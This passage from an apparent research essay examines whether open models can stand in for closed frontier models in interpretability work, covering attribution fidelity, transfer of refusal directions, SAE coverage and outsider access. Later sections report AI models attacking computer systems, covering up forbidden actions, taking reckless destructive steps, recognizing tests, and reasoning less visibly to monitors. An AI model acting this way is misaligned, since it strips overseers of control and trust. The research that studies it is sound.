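The team ran Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters locally. It accessed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through APIs. The main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The others were WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank), ANLI (deciding whether a statement follows from a text) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension).

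These are the medians over pairs of models. The last column gives how well attention in an open model predicted attributions in another model:

| Test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Attention fidelity | Attention predicting attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
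| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, first round | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their scores use a generalization of $r^2$ and aren't directly comparable with the others.

For pairs of one local and one hosted model, the BoolQ medians were slightly lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution. Half of these pairs include a hosted Llama model, whose weights are public, so these medians only partly describe closed models.

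Interfaces also limit which texts can be compared. When a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may not be among its top 19 tokens, and the team then had to drop that text. This removed a quarter of the data for a typical pair that included GPT-4.1. The scores therefore underrepresent the answers that a closed model is most certain of.

### Similar attention with different causes

The open models had almost the same attention patterns over a passage, but attention in one model explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's sentence attributions on BoolQ. This is partly because attention weights are never negative, whereas a sentence can favor either answer. When the team considered only the size of each effect, attention explained about 20% of the variation, and 12–14% when they deleted only sentences from the passage. Attention therefore gives some indication of whether a sentence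 matters, but almost no indication of which answer it supports.

This is a reason to be cautious about any claim of universality based on attention alone, such as the shared timing of Trott's previous-token heads.

The size of the change in activations is more informative. Its fidelity was 0.843 over all pieces of text, but mostly because deleting part of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) changes every model's activations a lot. For passage sentences alone, fidelity was 0.599. On those sentences, the size of the change in an open model also explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, about three times as much as attention did. Agreement on alignment with $v$ was poor, at 0.201 overall and 0.137 for passage sentences.

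Usama and Chang found a similar mismatch when they compared 16 open models. The CKA similarity between two models' activations averaged 0.951 on problems where the models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Even if these scores are inflated, high similarity did not guarantee the same answer.

### How much of the agreement is genuine

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 has to be compared with the values expected from chance and from perfect agreement. To estimate the chance level, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, using questions matched on the correct answer and on each model's answer. Fidelity was still 0.175, although the shuffled attributions were unrelated to the sentences' content. Nearly all of that came from deleting the question itself, which lowers any model's confidence in its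 answer. For passage sentences alone, the chance level was 0.017 and the observed fidelity was 0.404, so the models respond similarly to the sentences' content.

For the ceiling, they ran every model five more times. If $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the correlations between repeated runs of each model, random variation limits the fidelity to

$$F_{\text{attr}} \le \rho_S\,\rho_T$$

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the lowest ceiling of any pair, at 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Correcting every pair for this variation raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement. Noise doesn't explain the low score for single words either, because the open models gave identical results on every run and their fidelity fell just as sharply.

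Gemini returned identical outputs in all five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed. A surrogate that has passed a test against a closed model may therefore need retesting after the provider updates that model.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

The first version of the paper highlighted the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity. The November revision shows that much of this gap comes from mixing questions whose correct answers differ. In the six-question example above, prediction fidelity is 0.86 for all six questions but zero for the first three. The overall score is high only because the two models agree on which answers are true, even though they don't agree at all on which true answers are the most certain.

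The same thing happened on BoolQ:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are also right. The last two rows need caution because selecting only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The experiment suggests that overall agreement on answers is a poor estimate of how well an explanation will carry over from one model to another, but it does not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

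Agreement on answers still helps in choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the open model that best matches a target's log-odds is probably also among the best for identifying which sentences the target relies on.

Changing the instructions gave a more discouraging result than deleting text. The team replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives on 400 of the hardest ANLI problems. Agreement on the answers rose from an average of 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each answer shifted was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same developer, agreed much more on answers (0.840) but hardly more on shifts (0.095). An auditor who used an open model to predict how a closed one would react to new instructions would often be wrong.

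### Qwen as a guide to GPT-4o

Averages hide large differences between questions, so the team looked more closely at Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o on BoolQ. For each question, they found the passage sentence that most strongly supported Qwen's answer and called that sentence's attribution the "support". They then compared the third of questions that had the highest support to the rest.

| | Highest third by support | Other questions |
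|---|---|---|
| Qwen and GPT-4o have the same most influential sentence | 82% | 47% |
| Attribution fidelity for passage sentences | 0.57 | 0.14 |

On the highest third, a random guess would find GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would find it 63% of the time, so part of Qwen's success comes from easy cases. Still, Qwen did about as well as another hosted model would have, since pairs of hosted models had the same most influential sentence 78% of the time on the same questions.

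Calculating support requires no access to GPT-4o, so a user can work out in advance which of Qwen's explanations to trust. The method also worked for the other five hosted models, with 76–86% agreement on the third of questions with the highest support, and with Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate. Ranking questions by the surrogate's confidence instead did not help with any target, since a model's confidence can be high even when its answer doesn't depend on any one sentence.

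But the questions with high support are mostly ones to which Qwen answered "true" (more than 80%). A passage about a bridge might say that it carries trains, and that one sentence settles whether it does. If the passage never mentions trains, the answer may be "false", but deleting a sentence can't show which part of the passage the model relied on. Even among questions with high support, agreement was only 53–68% when Qwen answered "false".

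Qwen was also a poor stand-in for other models when they made mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on the highest third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence 66–80% of the time. Auditors usually care most about a closed model's errors, and a surrogate that doesn't make the same errors does little to explain them.

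All these experiments used tasks with a short list of allowed answers, so they didn't test how well a surrogate would explain an essay or a long chain of reasoning. The targets are also older models. Deleting text identifies what a model relies on but not the circuit that processes it, so two models could depend on the same sentence and process it through different circuits.

### Easier jobs for a surrogate

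Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, reported a much more favorable result for the same kind of explanation. They used methods such as LIME, which hides random parts of a prompt up to a thousand times and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from the parts left visible. This is expensive with GPT-4o, so they fitted the formula to a small Qwen model instead. That formula predicted GPT-4o's answers more than 90% as accurately as one fitted to GPT-4o itself.

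This doesn't contradict the Meta results. Liu and colleagues screened out tasks where the small model did badly and skipped prompts where the two models disagreed. They also scored whether the formula predicted the right answer, not whether it gave each piece of text the right weight. If hiding a few words seldom changes GPT-4o's answer, even a poor explanation will score well.

Liu and colleagues' practical test is more informative. They used the explanations to remove as many examples as possible from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, explanations from GPT-4o removed 60% of the examples, those from the small models removed 55%, and random deletion removed 46%. Liu and colleagues describe the small models' result as 91.7% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations. However, the small models' explanations provided about two-thirds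 of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's did.

Other uses of a stand-in don't require the two models to answer for the same reasons. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities in 2023, so Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, estimated its confidence from Llama 2. They ranked questions by confidence and averaged GPT-4's accuracy over growing shares of them, starting with the most confident. This average would be 73.5% with a random ranking. It was 80.5% when they ranked questions by GPT-4's own statements of confidence, and 82.1% when they used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer, which might differ from GPT-4's.

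This worked because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4 also gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of them, so its confidence scores ranked the questions very coarsely. Llama 2 could therefore indicate when GPT-4 was likely to be wrong without resembling it internally.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) used open models to find false statements in other models' writing. An open model reads a source document and an answer based on it, and a classifier uses measurements of the model's activations to judge whether the source supports the answer. On answers written by GPT-4, the two best versions scored 0.849, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did nearly as well on answers from five other models, which suggests that they detect a mismatch between answer and source regardless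 of which model wrote the answer. The method does not show why GPT-4 made a mistake.

The classifier also used the score of an existing hallucination detector, so its success doesn't come only from activations. On a dataset that Singh and colleagues had not used for training, all seven of their open models did 5–8 percentage points worse than a dedicated fact-checking model.

### Carrying a direction into another model

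Researchers with access to both models' activations can test whether a direction found in one model works in the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), using 11 open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to translate a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

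Adding a model's own refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests. The team measured how much of this effect the translated direction reproduced:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{translated}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the refusal rate with a given direction added, and $E_0$ is the rate with neither added. If a model's own direction raises the refusal rate from 0% to 80% and the translated direction raises it to 40%, $R$ is 50%.

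| Prompts used to fit the map | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% |
| The same questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions reproduced at most 1% of the effect. With the extra requests included, transfer worked as well between model families as within them, and a direction from Llama 3.2 1B worked in Llama 3.1 70B. This is strong evidence that these models represent refusal in corresponding ways. It also suggests that some earlier attempts to transfer directions failed because the maps were fitted on the wrong kind of text, rather than because the models differ.

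Translated directions can steer a model despite the low attribution fidelity on BoolQ, because steering is a less demanding test. Prediction and attribution fidelity would both be 1 if a linear map turned one model's activations into another's and matched their true-or-false directions, since the two models' log-odds would then be proportional on every question. Steering only requires a direction to raise the refusal rate over many prompts, and a translated direction can do that even if the two models respond differently to individual sentences.

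The method is little use to someone outside the company, because fitting the map requires the target's activations. Anyone with those activations wouldn't need a surrogate for refusal, because Armstrong and colleagues calculated the refusal direction inside the target from the same 32 requests, and it reproduced 97% of the full effect.

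## How the open models researchers study differ from closed frontier models

Outside researchers mostly choose open models that need little compute and already have interpretability tools. These models tend to be smaller and older than the closed models that auditors care about, and they may also differ in design, training data and training method. Experiments show that size and training data can change a model's mechanisms, but the effects of design and of reinforcement learning are much less clear.

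### Which models have ready-made tools

An SAE trained on one model's activations doesn't fit another's, so every new model needs its own set. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. In *RepBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for reading concepts from activations, Li, Bai and colleagues noted that neither Gemma collection fitted the newer Gemma 4 models as of mid-2026. Even a supported model can be only partly covered. Gemma Scope has SAEs for only some of the 42 layers in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

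Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute, and SAEs trained on too little data agree poorly with better-trained ones. A researcher with a small budget therefore has good reason to keep studying Gemma 2 rather than move to Gemma 4.

Researchers can answer some questions without SAEs. Li, Bai and colleagues tested how well several methods could recognize 94 subjects and skills, such as mathematical reasoning, from a model's activations. They built each detector from some benchmarks and tested it on a different one, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning one benchmark's format. Halfway through Gemma 2 9B, the best single SAE latent had an average score of 0.678, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction made by subtracting one average activation from another scored 0.779. Anyone can calculate such a direction for any open model with little compute, but they have to decide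 in advance what to look for, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody expected.

Memory is another constraint. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 such GPUs, just to load. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points to two public services that help, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

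### Size and age

These are some of the models that interpretability researchers have relied on most:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 0.12 billion | Circuit for indirect object identification |
| Pythia | 2023 | 0.014–12 billion | Comparisons across seeds and sizes |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 2–27 billion | Gemma Scope |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama Scope |
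| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 0.27–27 billion | Gemma Scope 2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2026 | 27 billion | Retest of Anthropic's J-space findings |

Some open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as Qwen3.6 27B. The two models differ much less in computation per token, because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on each token.

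Companies disclose very little about the design and training of their closed models, so outsiders can't say how much larger these are than open models, but the difference in age is easier to measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, on November 9, 2026, more than two years after Gemma 2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Gemma 2 can't do this kind of research, so researchers can't use it to study the mechanisms involved.

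### Scale and training data

There is good evidence that scale changes some mechanisms. In several open families, rhyme planning appeared or strengthened as models grew, and the models relied less on induction heads for few-shot tasks. Other mechanisms, such as Pythia's algorithm for indirect object identification, were stable. But most of these experiments used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and a trend between 1 and 27 billion may not continue at frontier scale.

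Researchers who study an open model in place of a closed one can avoid the most obvious failures by choosing a model that can do the task. A model that can't rhyme has no rhyme-planning circuit, but that isn't evidence about whether Claude has one. But good performance doesn't show that two models work the same way, since the Clock and Pizza networks both added perfectly using different algorithms.

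Training data also affects what a model learns. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the numbers in the training text weakened a transformer's representation of last digits. If a test question appeared in one model's training text but not another's, the first model may recall the answer while the second has to work it out, and researchers would then find different circuits behind the same answer.

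To check whether training data explains a difference between two models, researchers need to know what each model was trained on. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with their training data, code and checkpoints. Llama, Gemma and Qwen come with weights but not the full training data. A researcher who found that Gemma and a closed model behaved differently could therefore not tell whether data was the cause.

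### Mixtures of experts and undisclosed designs

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, with 8 to more than 256 experts in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains why this complicates activation patching. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation for "Texas" with the one for "California" in the middle of a model, and the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In a dense model, which uses all its neurons on every token, the patch changes only the input to the later layers. In a mixture of experts, it may also make later routers choose different experts, so part of the effect could come from the change of experts. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the patch with the original routing held fixed.

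Tokens in a mixture-of-experts model can take many possible routes through the experts, which makes circuits harder to search for. This is mostly evidence that these models are harder to study, not that they use different algorithms from dense models. A direct test would be to train dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same data, with several seeds of each, and compare their circuits for one task.

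Some newer designs break assumptions built into interpretability tools. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the 12 models in *RepBench*, has four parallel residual streams instead of one, so Li, Bai and colleagues had to write a separate version of the Jacobian lens for it. Subtracting average activations worked less well on this model (a score of 0.751) than on the other 11 (0.777 to 0.834). The models also differ in their training, so the design may not be the reason. Closed models could have equally unusual designs without outsiders knowing.

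Outsiders also can't be sure they are observing the model itself. A closed product may add hidden instructions, web search, filters or other software, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls the resulting difficulty the credit assignment problem. If a chatbot adds two long numbers correctly, it may have used a calculator, so the answer isn't evidence about circuits for addition. If it refuses a dangerous request, a separate filter may have blocked the answer. In that case, an auditor who compared the refusal with a refusal direction in Llama would be comparing a filter's behavior with a representation inside a model.

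### Reinforcement learning and unwritten reasoning

Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as correct answers or working code, rather than for predicting the next word of existing text. This could greatly change the model's internal mechanisms, but there is little direct evidence.

*RepBench* includes one relevant pair, Qwen3-8B and a model of the same size and design that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. All four methods of reading concepts scored 0.026 to 0.050 lower on DeepSeek's version. This suggests that training on reasoning changes how models represent some concepts, or at least how easy those concepts are to read. But this is only one pair, the test didn't examine circuits, and imitating a reasoning model differs from reinforcement learning. The comparison of Ouro-2.6B with its reasoning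 version also found a difference, but that result is preliminary.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, December 3, 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because successive models can differ in size, data and training at once.

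Whatever its cause, the change matters for anyone studying an open model in place of a closed one. On a three-step problem, a model that writes out each step can read the result back from its own text and start the next step with a fresh pass through its layers. A model that answers immediately has to do all three steps in one pass and carry the intermediate results in its residual stream. Both could give the same answer, but a researcher who had studied only the first might never find a circuit that links the steps internally. They would also overestimate how much of the second model's reasoning an auditor could see by reading its output.

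### What open models are good for

Some questions are easier to answer with open models than from inside a frontier company. Researchers need several training runs of the same model to find out whether a mechanism depends on chance, and checkpoints saved during training to find out when it forms. Anyone can download ten seeds of Pythia-410M, but a company is unlikely to train a frontier model ten times just to compare the runs.

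Researchers can also repeat experiments on downloaded weights years later, whereas closed models change and are then withdrawn. For example, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test of identifying prime numbers that compared two 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released three months apart. Scores differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model, and neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available.

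Findings about simple mechanisms in open models have also tended to hold in other models. Induction heads appear in models from different developers, and both Gemma and Claude get from Dallas to Austin in two steps, by way of Texas. Finding a mechanism in even one open model proves that training can produce it, which gives people inside a company something specific to look for in their own models.

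Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This standard is useful for studying open models as surrogates because outsiders can apply part of it to a closed model. They could find a mechanism in Llama, work out which unusual prompts should make it fail, and check whether GPT fails on the same prompts. Repeated correct predictions would be good evidence that GPT uses a similar mechanism, though a different one could fail on the same prompts. Qwen successfully identified the sentences GPT-4o relied on, which is a modest step in this direction, but this worked mainly for questions where one sentence determined the answer.

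### When only the model itself will do

The same reasoning can't show that a closed model lacks a feature or circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that failing to find a deception circuit in an SAE or similar simplified replacement doesn't mean that the original model has none. The survey isn't discussing open surrogates here, but its warning applies even more strongly to them, because researchers train an SAE to reproduce a particular model's activations, and nobody trained Llama to reproduce Claude's.

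Many safety questions are also about what one model did on one occasion. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was internally representing when it acted, and researchers can't learn that by studying a different model.

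Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reported that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An open model might take the same actions without representing them as transgressive, or might represent them that way and stop. Neither result would show whether the claim about Mythos 5 is true.

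Anthropic also measures how often a model internally treats a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness seems to have influenced a specific choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Someone outside Anthropic studying a Qwen model could not have estimated these figures or guessed which Claude model would have the highest.

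However, people without inside access can't settle such questions themselves. The figures above appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an outsider's critique of the company's safety report. The critique argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make it unclear how common this awareness is, and that Anthropic barely estimates how much it changes the model's behavior. An outsider with access could try to answer both questions, but cheema can only ask Anthropic to publish more.

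### Taking the method from one model to another

Even if findings from open models don't hold for a closed frontier model, the methods behind them might still work on it. Researchers could develop a technique on the models they have, and the closed model's developers or auditors could rerun it there.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a technique that has already moved between closed and open models. It uses two language models. One, $V$, turns an activation $x$ into a written description, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone:

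$$\hat{x} = R\big(V(x)\big)$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The team then published its training code and trained versions for several open models.

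Both $V$ and $R$ start as copies of the model under study, so each new model needs its own pair. Each model also needs its own checks, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods, and someone using the technique on Qwen would have to do the same.

Researchers have also improved the Jacobian lens since it spread from Claude to open models. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in the text, including some that add mostly noise. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, groups the activations at each layer $\ell$ into clusters and calculates a separate matrix $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$. It then combines these matrices using learned weights:

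$$J_\ell = \sum_c w_{\ell,c}\, J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the old lens. The code is public, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6 27B.

Two leading teams have shifted towards work that suits this approach. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. Teams that have to explain a particular model's recent behaviour need a reliable tool more than a general theory of circuits.

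Trott argues that it would still matter whether findings generalize even if AI agents could analyze every important model from scratch, though automation does make that approach more attractive. One good reason to agree is that anyone who trusts an automated tool on a new model already assumes that something generalizes, because the evidence that the tool works comes from other models. That assumption can fail. For example, the same circuit-finding method made Gemma and Llama look different partly because Gemma has fewer attention heads per layer. Another reason is that analyzing every model separately would not explain why some models have a mechanism and others don't, or predict whether the next one will.

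### What access outsiders have now

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* found no closed model that gives users access to its internal states, and concluded that outside researchers cannot do mechanistic research on such models.

A few organizations are starting to work inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI began a first phase of "embedded assessments" with the AI evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. They are meant to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

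This doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors can study circuits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). The review could be very useful, but much of it can be done without reading any activations.

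Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched that pledge on September 12. Evaluators with the access of an employee on the interpretability team could patch activations, train an SAE, or run the same test on the closed model and an open one, none of which they could do if limited to reviewing evaluations.

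Few organizations have the expertise to examine a frontier model's internals, and the companies they would examine are also their likely investors, customers and buyers, which raises a question about their independence. Goodfire, for example, has funding from Anthropic, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help but can't enlarge the pool of experts.

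Companies could help outside researchers without giving them access to a model's internals. They could keep old versions available, offer the model without the surrounding software, and report the probability of any word a researcher chooses. These measures would make behavioral comparisons between open and closed models much more reliable, but researchers still could not compare circuits.
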